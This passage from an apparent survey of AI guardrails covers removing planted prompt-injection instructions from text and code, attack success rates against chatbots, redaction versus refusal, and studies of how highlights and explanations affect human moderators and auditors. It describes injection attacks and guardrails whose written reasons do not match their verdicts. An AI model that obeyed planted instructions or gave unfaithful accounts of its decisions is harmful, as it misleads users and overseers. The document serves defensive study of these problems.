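Removing only the flagged tokens preserves the most text but may leave part of an instruction behind. Removing whole sentences makes such fragments less likely, but it can delete a fact that shares a sentence with the attack.

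Code needs more care because deleting part of it can stop a program from working. *CodeSentinel* (2026) edits only the copy of the files that the AI model reads. In a stricter mode, it also checks the edited code and rejects any change that breaks the syntax. Its F1 for locating planted material averaged 0.80 across six kinds of attack, ranging from 0.66 to 0.90, while the best alternative averaged 0.70. Errors are common enough that removal can't be the only defence.

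*SPILLWAY* (2026) therefore separates cleaning the text from controlling the agent's actions. One part replaces planted instructions with a harmless placeholder, so the agent continues with the user's task. Another checks the agent's attempted actions and can stop a harmful one even if the cleaning missed the instruction behind it. The cleaning rules also remove claims that a payee's bank account has changed, which blocks a common kind of fraud but presumably also hides some genuine changes.

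### Passing on only approved text

In *Highlight & Summarize*, Cherubin and Paverd (2025) mark the spans of text that may pass instead of those to remove. Their method protects chatbots that answer questions using a company's trusted documents against misuse by users.

One model, the highlighter, reads the user's question and picks relevant passages from the documents. Software checks that each passage appears word for word in a document, doesn't overlap another and meets a minimum word count. A second model, the summariser, receives only these passages, guesses the question and writes the answer. The summariser can't follow instructions in the user's message because it never receives that message.

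The software check is essential because users can still manipulate the highlighter. Cherubin and Paverd sent 1,028 known attack prompts that tried to make the system send an email. The prompts succeeded 81% of the time against an ordinary chatbot and 93% of the time against the highlighter alone, but never against the full system. The minimum length stops users from making the highlighter build a new sentence from single words.

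Cherubin and Paverd also give a mathematical argument. Suppose an attacker wants to produce a particular output with a probability of at least β. The probabilities of all the outputs for one input add up to 1, so each input can produce at most 1/β outputs that reliably. If P is the set of possible inputs, the attacker can reliably obtain at most

|P| / β

different outputs. An ordinary chatbot accepts almost any text, so P is enormous. A 1,000-word document has only 500,500 continuous passages, so a summariser that receives one of them has far fewer possible inputs. The bound limits how many outputs an attacker can choose from, but it doesn't show that those outputs are harmless. A passage that states a bank's rule without the exception in the next paragraph could still mislead a customer.

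The restriction need not make answers worse. On two sets of questions, a language model graded 95% and 89% of the answers from one version of the system as correct, compared with 94% and 86% for an ordinary chatbot. But this version declined only 1% of the questions that the documents couldn't answer, compared with 24% for the ordinary chatbot. A highlighter trained on similar questions declined 99% of the unanswerable ones, but it answered only about 61% of the answerable ones correctly.

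In this design, if the highlighter misses a passage, the user gets an incomplete answer but no unapproved text. This protection depends on the documents being trustworthy, because an instruction planted in one of them could pass the check like any other passage. The system would also suit questions about a bank's fees better than questions about a customer's balance, which isn't in any approved document.

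### Choosing between masking and blocking

A missed span is often the worst error because nobody may notice it, and the bank can't take back personal data it has already sent. Needless masking can garble the text. Walia and colleagues note that "Will" can be a name or a verb, and that "black" can describe a person or an object that may be evidence. A needless refusal withholds the whole answer, but the user notices immediately and can rephrase the request or complain.

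*ASIRF* (2026), which describes a redaction system, treats a missed value as a severe failure and extra masking as a mild one. That is reasonable for a customer-support message, but OpenAI warns that in medical, legal and financial work, too much masking can remove facts that people need for a decision. bc2 partly guards against garbled text by comparing the redacted narrative with the original and trying again if more than 10% of the characters have changed, not counting the expected redactions.

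The leak probabilities allow a rough comparison of redaction with refusal. If redaction has an 18% chance of leaking something, it is better than refusing as long as a leak is less than about 5.5 times as bad as a refusal. With fifty identifiers and a 64% chance of a leak, that limit falls to about 1.6 times. Both limits would be lower if they included the harm from garbled text.

Commercial products let operators make part of this choice. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails masks only sensitive information, which fits the condition for redaction. It has separate settings for prompts and responses, so a bank could mask account numbers in customers' messages before sending them to an outside model and block any response that contains another customer's balance.

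Masking hides only the private terms that the detector finds. In Groot and Coristine's comparison, Bedrock Guardrails found 63.8% of private terms, Privacy Filter 97.4% and Rampart 98.4%. The test favours Rampart, which was trained on text from the same collection. Developers should measure recall on their own company's messages before relying on masking.

The command-line tool for Privacy Filter, an open filter, can replace each span with its type, such as "private address", or with a general "redacted" marker. Showing the type helps a model understand the sentence but also lets a reader learn more about what was removed. Rampart, also open, has a list of details to keep, including postcodes, that is fixed in its source code. An operator who wants to mask postcodes has to edit the code and rebuild the software.

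An operator can also choose the action based on the number of detected spans. If the filter finds two identifiers in a short message, masking them is probably enough. But a filter that finds fifty in a long report has probably missed at least one more, so the system should hold the report until a person has checked it.

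## Which format helps human reviewers

When the system sends a flagged message to a human reviewer, the classifier's output determines what the reviewer sees first. For the bank email, that might be the label "unsafe: privacy", a highlight on "read me my landlord's balance", or a written explanation that the customer wants someone else's data. Researchers have compared displays like these by measuring reviewers' speed, accuracy, distress and over-reliance (accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong).

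### Professional moderators

Calabrese and colleagues (2024) tested 25 moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts from the PLEAD dataset: 800 with no help, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags on the offending words. For "Immigrants are parasites", the policy help would give a general rule against comparing protected groups to insects, while the tags would mark the target and the comparison in the post.

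| Result, compared with the post alone | Policy rule | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators clearly faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators with no clear change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators clearly slower | 7 | 3 |
| Moderators who used it consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Moderators who looked at it only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Moderators who ignored it | 12% | 8% |

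The moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average, so the tags saved 7.4% of their time. The policy rule saved them no time. A 7.4% saving would cut the 91 hours of reviewing in the earlier example by just under seven hours. In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags.

All three moderators who slowed down with tags had seen them in their first block of posts. Almost half of the moderators said the posts were unlike the ones they usually review, so these three may have needed time to adjust. This adjustment period probably didn't favour the tags overall, since each display came first for eight or nine moderators.

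The tags didn't change accuracy. Overall accuracy is a weak test here, because a moderator who approved every flag without reading would have been right about the 90% of posts that broke the policy. The harmless posts are a better test, since their tags wrongly suggested a violation. Accuracy didn't change significantly on those either, so the moderators don't seem to have gained speed by trusting the tags blindly.

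But these tags were unusually good, because Calabrese and colleagues used PLEAD's human-made tags and edited them first. The best available model reached an F1 of only 53%. They then added errors so that 10% of the posts were harmless but falsely flagged and another 10% were hateful but wrongly explained. Even at this level, moderators complained about the mistakes. A detector that made many more mistakes might save no time, because moderators would have to check every tag or learn to ignore them.

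### Crowdworkers and implied hate

*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) used tags from a model. GPT-4o tagged the training data, and a smaller entity-recognition model learned to produce the same tags. Some tags marked the intent of a phrase, such as a threat or derogation, and others marked the group it mentioned. One hundred crowdworkers then each judged about 63 posts from the *Latent Hatred* collection, where the hate is often implied.

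The crowdworkers saw seven displays between them. Three were controls that used randomly chosen highlights or confidence scores to test whether people benefit from the information itself or just from seeing any highlight or score.

| Display | Accuracy | Seconds per post | Usefulness of highlights, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 67% | 27.0 | – |
| Intent highlights | 79% | 33.3 | 3.81 |
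| Random intent highlights | 66% | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Group highlights | 68% | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random group highlights | 64% | 39.5 | 2.54 |
| Classifier's confidence | 71% | 31.8 | – |
| Random confidence | 67% | 33.7 | – |

Highlighting the words that showed intent raised reviewers' accuracy by 12 percentage points, to well above the classifier's 70%. Highlighting only the group a post mentioned hardly helped, probably because a post can mention a group without attacking it. Reviewers gave real and random confidence scores almost the same ratings, which suggests they couldn't tell whether a score meant anything.

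Reviewers were more accurate with intent highlights, but slower. At these speeds, a reviewer would judge 133 posts an hour without highlights and get 44 wrong, or judge 108 with intent highlights and get 23 wrong. Correct decisions would fall slightly, from 89 to 85 an hour, so the highlights are worth using only if a mistake does more harm than a delay. Most moderation teams would probably accept the delay for serious threats but not for mild insults.

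There are two reasons to be careful with the 79% figure. Five senior moderators chose the posts from a version of the dataset that already had tags, and they may have preferred posts whose tags made sense. An intent tag is also close to a verdict, so a reviewer who sees "threat" above a phrase can answer "hateful" without thinking about the phrase. The random highlights don't rule this out. Comparing accuracy on posts with right and wrong tags would show how often reviewers just followed the tags.

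### Speed in one study, accuracy in the other

The Snapchat moderators got faster but no more accurate, while the crowdworkers got more accurate but slower. Expertise probably explains the difference. The moderators already knew the policy, and the best of them agreed with the reference labels on 92% of posts without any help, so tags could save them some searching but add little to what they knew. The crowdworkers started at 67% and had more to learn.

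The posts differed too. In "Immigrants are parasites", the tags point to something a moderator would see anyway. In a post that only hints at a stereotype, an intent tag can point out a meaning the reader missed, which the reader then has to stop and consider. That would explain both the higher accuracy and the extra six seconds.

The source of the tags is a less convincing explanation. People wrote the tags for the Snapchat study and a model produced the others, so the Snapchat tags should have improved accuracy more, if anything. But the two studies differed in all these ways at once, so nobody can say how much each difference mattered.

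An older experiment suggests that expertise is not the whole explanation. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested 480 crowdworkers on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The crowdworkers estimated what share of a 54-person panel had called each comment toxic, choosing one of four ranges. Some saw only a classifier's prediction, some saw only highlights on the words behind it, and others saw both or neither.

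Highlights didn't improve accuracy, which stayed between 51% and 54% in these four groups. People who saw a prediction with highlights took 9.95 seconds per comment, compared with 11.87 for those who saw only the prediction. But people with no help took 10.16 seconds, so the highlights mainly offset the delay caused by the prediction. Carton and colleagues deliberately chose many comments that the classifier had got wrong, which made it a poor guide.

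The highlights changed the kind of mistake people made. Among people who saw no prediction, adding highlights raised the share of estimates that were too low from 28% to 35% and reduced the share that were too high from 18% to 13%. This is probably because the model tended to leave a comment unmarked when it judged the toxicity to be low, so people took a lack of highlights to mean that the comment wasn't toxic. Similarly, if a span detector missed the request in the bank email and highlighted only the name and account number, a reviewer might approve the email.

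Poor highlights can also do harm in longer texts. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to classify product reviews and research abstracts of up to 4,000 characters (roughly 600 words). They varied the share of documents with useful highlights from none to all. Highlights reduced effort but didn't raise accuracy, and poor highlights could lower it.

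These results suggest that the quality of the detector matters more than whether to highlight spans. The high ratings that people gave REMEDy's spans also don't show that highlighting helps reviewers, because a span can make sense to a reviewer without improving their decision.

### Distress

Reviewing abuse all day can cause lasting psychological harm, so a display that reduced exposure to it would be valuable even if it saved no time. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (2023), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied this by having 283 people judge 12 tweets about Asian people and COVID-19. A classifier had flagged all 12 as hateful, but only six were. One group saw no explanation, and another saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the classifier. A third saw a counterfactual, a slightly edited version of the tweet that the classifier would not flag.

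Participants rated six negative feelings, such as sadness and anger, on five-point scales before and after the task. The total rose by 3.4 points without an explanation and by 1.7 with highlights. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights let people look at a few words without taking in the whole hateful sentence. This could also lead to mistakes, since someone who reads only "parasites" can't tell an attack on immigrants from a complaint about artists.

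The evidence for this benefit is weak. Five measures and three displays allowed 15 comparisons, and about one in twenty would reach the usual threshold for significance by chance. The improvement in distress passed that threshold only narrowly. Results from twelve tweets are also little evidence of what would happen over a full working day.

Counterfactuals did worse. People who saw them agreed more with stereotypes about Asian people afterwards than people who saw no explanation, perhaps because the display presented some edited tweets as acceptable when they were still hateful. Nguyen and colleagues also found that counterfactuals affected Asian and non-Asian participants differently on two measures. Highlights affected the two groups more similarly, though not identically.

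The same study reports significantly better accuracy with highlights (47.6% on average) than with counterfactuals (46.5%). These averages are too close together to produce the effect size it reports, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. Both averages are below the 50% that someone would get by calling every tweet hateful.

A system can also use the spans to hide the worst words instead of drawing attention to them. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covered the name of the targeted group with a grey box and used a language model to soften the offensive phrases. In the full version, moderators could click to see the original words. Eighty people in four groups reviewed 100 comments in a simulated moderation job.

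The tool didn't measurably reduce fatigue or negative emotion, although participants said in interviews that it gave them time to prepare for the hateful words. With about 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 80% in every group, and recall was slightly higher in the groups that saw softened phrases, so hiding the words didn't make people miss more hate.

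However, participants who saw the edited comments rated them as less severe. This matters when severity determines the penalty, such as whether a user gets a warning or loses an account. In those cases, moderators should probably see the original comment before deciding.

### Written explanations

Some researchers have given reviewers written explanations instead of highlights. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) gave 454 crowdworkers 30 posts, of which ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but weren't. One set of workers saw explanations by experts, and another saw explanations by GPT-3.5. Each explanation covered either the targeted group and the implied stereotype or the reason the post was harmless. A third set saw only the name of the targeted group with each post, and a fourth saw the posts alone.

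The experts' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 on the harmless look-alikes. GPT-3.5's raised it by only 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts, where just 60% of its explanations were correct. The median time per post was under 11 seconds without explanations, and explanations added four to five seconds.

People who were shown only the name of the targeted group took almost as long, and it didn't help them decide. 56% of them found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those shown full explanations. This fits the weak result for group highlights in Carvallo and colleagues' study. In the bank email, marking "landlord" as the person affected would raise a question that the reviewer would still have to answer.

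On the easy posts, people were right at least 97% of the time with either kind of full explanation, so there was little to gain from the extra reading. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing explanations only for hard cases. A guardrail could do this by adding an explanation only when its score is close to the threshold, although its explanations are also most likely to be wrong in those cases.

Wrong explanations can be persuasive. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5's explanation described a subtly toxic post as harmless, and human accuracy on that post fell from 55% to 40%. In another, its explanation of a stereotype about transgender people raised accuracy by about 20 points. The average gain therefore combines higher accuracy on some posts with lower accuracy on others.

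To test persuasion directly, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, had GPT-3 argue that each of 100 tweets was hateful, and separately that it was not, whatever the correct label. Across the whole study, 2,400 people rated the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). The table shows average ratings with the shorter explanations.

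| What people saw | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Argument that it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Argument that it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both arguments | 3.14 | 3.97 |

Showing people a single argument changed their opinions, sometimes in the wrong direction, while showing them both arguments left the averages almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. That figure is less reliable than the averages, because only three people rated each tweet in each condition, and different people took part in each condition. Some majority decisions would therefore have changed even if no explanations had been shown.

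Showing reviewers arguments for both sides gives them more to read. When GPT-3 reasoned step by step, the two arguments together averaged 173 words, far longer than the tweet, and 69 of the 300 people who saw them didn't scroll down to read everything. Excluding those 69 people reduced the number of misclassified tweets further, so the method seems to work best for people who read both arguments, which tired moderators may not do.

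### Passages, documents and arguments

In several newer studies, people check factual answers from AI systems instead of judging abuse. The task is similar to reviewing a guardrail's flag, since the person has to decide whether the text supports an AI's conclusion. These studies also compare showing people material from the source, which a marked span resembles, with showing them an argument about what the source means.

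Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw only an explanation from a language model. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

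| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the groups differed greatly in over-reliance. People with written explanations accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, two to three times as many as the other groups. Their overall accuracy stayed high because they also accepted nearly all of the right answers. A safety team that measured only accuracy would miss this over-reliance. On a service where most flags are false, reviewers who agreed with every explanation would refuse many harmless requests.

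The test put written explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, though its responses sometimes included objections. The people given these explanations also couldn't open the article to check.

People who saw the paragraphs rejected more correct answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm a complicated answer. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. Similarly, a reviewer who sees a highlight in a long conversation could dismiss a real violation because the evidence is in a part the detector didn't mark.

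Letting people check the source seems to help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone could open two source documents in the same window. People without a written explanation accepted 35.5% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 39.5% for people given an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% for people given an explanation of the system's uncertainty. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

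People read less when they had an explanation. Of those with one, 55% to 57% opened every document, compared with 83% of those without. Even so, people used the documents far more than in earlier studies, where participants followed only 10% to 28% of links to outside pages. This is a good reason for a safety tool to show the customer's question beside a highlighted "$8,140" instead of one click away in another system.

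All of Warren and colleagues' participants saw the AI's verdict, so the study can't show whether the verdict itself misled them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing parts of the AI's output one at a time. The AI searched the web to check sentences from a chatbot's answers, chose quotations as evidence, reasoned about them and gave a judgement. Human raters saw all, some or none of this output.

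The researchers focused on the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, where the AI was least confident. Individual raters working alone were right about 69% of the time on these, compared with about 60% for the AI. Giving raters search results and quotations raised their accuracy to 73%. When the AI's judgement, which the raters didn't see, was right, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71% to 79%. When it was wrong, raters with the evidence did no worse than those without it.

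Adding the AI's reasoning and judgement helped raters more when the AI was right and misled them more when it was wrong. Raters were right 84% to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than raters working alone when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing the judgement by itself didn't significantly increase over-reliance, but showing it with a confidence score did.

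This matters for guardrails because a sensible system sends people the cases that are hardest for the classifier, and its explanations are least reliable on those cases. Human review still improved accuracy across all the sentences, from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% when several people voted on the uncertain ones, and to 91.3% when those people were also given evidence.

When Jain and colleagues repeated the test after the raters had gained practice, evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the display with reasoning, judgements and confidence reduced it. This fits the Snapchat result, where tags made experienced moderators faster but no more accurate. A company should therefore test a display again after its reviewers have used it for a few months.

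A labelled span is part evidence and part argument. The reviewer can check the quoted words, such as "read me my landlord's balance", but the label "request for another person's data" is a judgement. The fact-checking studies suggest showing the quoted words prominently and making the surrounding text easy to read. They give less reason to add a paragraph defending the verdict, except perhaps where the harm is only implied.

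### Long conversations

The experiments on highlights mostly used single posts that people could read in under a minute. A conversation with an AI model can contain dozens of long replies, so finding the relevant part may take much more time than judging it. Highlights could save far more than 1.34 seconds in such a conversation, but a passage the detector misses could also do more harm, because a reviewer is unlikely to read all the unmarked text.

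The closest evidence comes from Reddit, where discussions can branch into hundreds of comments. *Needling Through the Threads* (2025) describes Needle, a tool that highlights toxic comments and shows toxicity measures for each part of a discussion. Moderators said it directed their attention better than Reddit's own tools, and three said it helped them catch comments they might have missed. These are opinions from interviews, not measurements of what moderators caught or overlooked. Needle also marks whole comments that are toxic on their own, whereas a harmful AI conversation may consist of turns that each look innocent.

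Some designs from late 2026 are closer to reviewing AI systems. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a detector flags responses from a generative AI model that may be failures, and a human auditor confirms or dismisses each flag. A company would use the same arrangement with a guardrail, but this arrangement does not settle what the auditor should see beside the flag.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a more useful kind of experiment, in which machine-learning researchers look for errors in a long paper written by an AI system. Everyone gets the paper and its code, but only some can question an AI auditor. Researchers could run a similar experiment with long AI conversations, giving some reviewers only a verdict and others marked spans, and including cases where the detector marked the wrong message.

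## Explaining a decision and auditing it later

A highlight can look convincing even if the classifier relied on other words. A reviewer who sees "read me my landlord's balance" highlighted will probably assume that those words caused the flag, when the classifier might have reacted to "account" instead. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, distinguishes between the plausibility and the faithfulness of a rationale, such as a highlight. A rationale is plausible if people find it convincing, which researchers usually measure by comparing it with human marks, and faithful if the model actually relied on it.

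The difference matters when someone acts on the reason. If the bank tells Dana Reyes that the landlord request caused the flag, Reyes can rewrite the email without that request. But if the real trigger was the word "account", the new email will be flagged too.

### Two deletion tests

DeYoung and colleagues test faithfulness by deleting text and running the model again. Let m(x) be the model's probability for its original label on the text x, and let r be the marked words:

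comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the real reason should lower the score. Confusingly, sufficiency should be close to zero, because the real reason alone should keep the score high. The table applies both tests to the bank email, which scored 0.81 for privacy. The other scores are invented.

| Marked words | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score on them alone | Sufficiency |
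|---|---|---|---|---|
| "read me my landlord's balance" | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| "landlord's" | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| "Dana Reyes" | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.74 |

The full request passes both tests, and the name fails both. "Landlord's" passes only the removal test. Without that word, Reyes would be asking for their own balance, but the word alone isn't a request.

The removal test can also fail a good rationale. If the email asked for the landlord's balance twice and the detector marked only one request, the other would keep the score high. Deletion also leaves broken sentences unlike those the model was trained on, so the score can fall just because the text is strange. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also removed random words for comparison. The table shows average comprehensiveness when they removed between 1% and 50% of the tokens, starting with those each method ranked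 highest. LIME estimates each word's effect by running the model on altered copies of the text.

| Task | Random words | Attention | Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.058 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 |
| Checking claims against sources | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.081 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 |

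On two of these tasks, removing the words with the most attention had little more effect than removing random ones. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that the network has already mixed information between tokens by the time it assigns attention, so a high weight on "balance" may partly reflect other words. Yet attention matched human marks on movie reviews better than LIME did, so the display that people prefer can be the less faithful one.

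### HateXplain's results

Mathew and colleagues ran both tests on their hate speech models, using the five highest-ranked tokens in each post. In the table, "with highlights" means the model was trained on the human highlights as well as the labels.

| Model and source of the marked words | Match with people (token F1) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older network with highlights, attention | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
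| BERT, attention | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT with highlights, attention | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT with highlights, LIME | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

The words that best matched human highlights had the lowest comprehensiveness in the table. But this compares different models, and a less confident model's probability has less room to fall. The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because both methods explain the same model's verdicts. LIME did better than attention on both deletion tests.

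In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with newer training methods. Eilertsen and colleagues' method, which trains part of BERT's attention to match the highlights, reached a token F1 of 0.651, compared with 0.411 for the earlier BERT with highlights. Comprehensiveness barely changed, from 0.424 to 0.417. Sufficiency improved from 0.160 to −0.013, and the negative value means that the model was slightly more confident when it saw only the marked words than when it saw the whole text.

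The tests can also rank methods differently depending on whether they delete words or only weaken them. On the standard sufficiency test, which deletes words, Eilertsen and colleagues' method scored −0.013, beating the 0.067 of a method that first trains a model to predict hidden parts of the human highlights. Muscato and colleagues also used a softer version that weakens each token according to its attention weight, and the order reversed, with 0.283 for Eilertsen and colleagues' method and 0.145 for the other. Muscato and colleagues trained each model from only one random starting point, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

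### Where the reason comes from

A system can get its reasons in several ways, and each design guarantees something different about faithfulness.

| Design | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Attribution after the verdict | The method tests the real classifier, but gives only an estimate |
| Verdict and spans from one model | Nothing about whether the spans caused the verdict |
| Verdict from the spans alone | No unmarked text reached the final decision step |
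| Prose after the verdict | The prose did not cause the verdict |
| Prose before the verdict | The prose could have affected the verdict, but may not have |

Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP work with any classifier, even one that returns only a score. LIME deletes different combinations of words from the text, runs the classifier on each edited copy and fits a simple model to the results. The twelve-word bank email has only 4,096 combinations, so a program could try them all. A long document has too many to try, so the explanation depends on which ones the program samples.

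*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares these methods with its own guardrail, LEG, which returns a verdict and the unsafe words together. On the Aegis 2.0 test set, LEG's words matched the reference words with an F1 of 79.6, compared with 45.9 for SHAP and 31.7 for LIME. The paper concludes that attribution after the verdict is less effective. But the comparison measures plausibility, and it favours LEG, which was trained on reference words produced by the same method as those in the test set. SHAP and LIME had to explain a classifier that was not trained on such words, and they could score badly even if they explained it faithfully.

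The reference words came from GPT-4o-mini. Islam and Surdeanu asked it why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe. They kept its words only if it accepted the true premise and rejected the false one. This filters out cases where GPT-4o-mini justifies either label, but the remaining words are still reasons for the dataset's label, not for LEG's decision.

LEG has one encoder with two small classifiers on top, one for the prompt and one for each word. Nothing forces the prompt classifier to use the words that the other one marks. To check whether it does, Islam and Surdeanu masked the words that LEG had marked with the most confidence and measured the F1 of its verdicts again. These are the results for the largest version, trained and tested on the same dataset in each column:

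| Marked words masked | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| 1 | 66.1 | 83.9 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 80.2 |
| 3 | 37.8 | 77.7 |

On Aegis 2.0, the verdict clearly depends on the marked words, but on WildGuardMix most verdicts stay the same when three marked words are masked, perhaps because its prompts contain more signs of harm. The results don't include a comparison with masking random words. Changed verdicts are also questionable evidence of faithfulness here. Masking "kill" in "How to kill someone?" removes the harm, so any good classifier should change its verdict, whether or not its explanation had pointed to that word.

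*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a later model from the same group that generates more text before its decision. ARBITER generates an argument that a prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe, then compares them. It then outputs a label, followed by the phrases behind an unsafe decision. Islam and colleagues report that the decisions depend on these phrases. But the label comes before the phrases in the output, so generating them can't have affected it.

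The strongest guarantee comes from a model in which one part extracts spans and another bases the verdict on those spans alone. DeYoung and colleagues treat such models as faithful by construction, provided the two parts are independent. If they are trained together, the extractor could learn to encode the verdict in its choice of spans, for example by selecting a comma for "safe" and a full stop for "unsafe". Even without such a code, the design doesn't explain why the extractor chose those spans.

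The words a model based its verdict on can also fail to convince a reader. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, one extraction model trained only on labels reached a macro F1 of 0.903 for its verdicts, but its extracts matched human marks with an F1 of only 0.379. Training the extractor on human marks raised the match to 0.692 and the verdict score to 0.917. An ordinary model that read everything scored 0.960 on its verdicts, while a design that trained its two parts separately scored 0.733. On checking claims, separate training did not lower the score, with an F1 of 0.877 compared with 0.870 for a model that read everything. How much the verdict score drops depends on whether the extract contains the information needed for the decision, which is a serious concern for the spa booking and other harms spread across several pages.

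A fixed rule can replace the second part. PLEAD's rule computes the verdict from tags, and the "any span" rule does the same for REMEDy's entity-recognition models. An auditor can check that step by hand, but still has to ask why the detector produced those tags.

### Reasons in prose

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail from Alibaba that gives its risk category as the first token and can then write an explanation. Its training maximises

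log P(category | text) + log P(explanation | category, text)

The classifier chooses the category first, then generates an explanation that depends on it. This saves time, because the system can act on the first token and generate the explanation only for an audit or a review. The explanation may still correctly describe why the classifier chose the category, as a person can explain a quick judgement afterwards, but the training objective doesn't measure whether it does.

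An explanation can contradict the system's decision. YuFeng-XGuard blocks a text only if the probability of the chosen category reaches the operator's threshold. If it gives the bank email a privacy score of 0.60 and the threshold is 0.80, the email passes, but an auditor who later requests the explanation may get a paragraph describing the email as a privacy violation. The log needs to include the score and threshold so that the auditor can see why the email passed.

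OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes its reasoning before the verdict, so the reasoning could affect the result. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) argues that in similar models it rarely does. Na generated new reasoning for the same inputs with GuardReasoner, a guardrail that also reasons first, and the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of them. Na also trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the moment of the verdict and applied it near the start of the reasoning. The probe's estimate of the probability of harm was about 0.67 at both points.

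This is good evidence that the reasoning seldom reverses a first impression, but it doesn't prove that the reasoning is irrelevant, because a reliable method should reach the same answer when repeated. The flat average could also hide changes in opposite directions. A stronger test would replace the reasoning with an argument for the other verdict and check whether the answer changed to match.

Na also trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter model with and without reasoning. Reasoning did not improve the average F1, which was 81.35 with it and 81.42 without it. Na accepts that a written reason is still useful to an operator who needs an audit trail, and suggests producing one only on request.

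A reason can also fail in a way that an auditor can see without access to the model. In Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, guardrails sometimes describe a harmful intention and then answer "safe", or describe a harmless request and answer "unsafe". Wang, Chu and colleagues have another model score whether the reason applies the policy correctly (S_pg) and whether the verdict follows from it (S_de), then combine the scores:

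consistency = λ × S_pg + (1 − λ) × S_de

The weight λ sets the balance between S_de and S_pg. A low S_de would indicate the contradictions, and a low S_pg would indicate a reason that cites an irrelevant rule. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, a standard training method scored higher than ConsisGuard on consistency (9.65 against 9.36 on prompts) but lower on F1 (80.7 against 81.6). A model's verdicts can consistently follow from bad reasons. A model can also reach a verdict first and then write a reason that fits it, which is why Wang and colleagues also train the internal components that link the reasoning to the verdict.

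The way such models are trained to explain their decisions does little to prevent this. Li and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the correct label and category and asked it to write explanations, which became 1,383 initial training examples for their guardrail. Later training rewarded the right format, label and category, so a fluent explanation unrelated to the decision could still receive the full reward.

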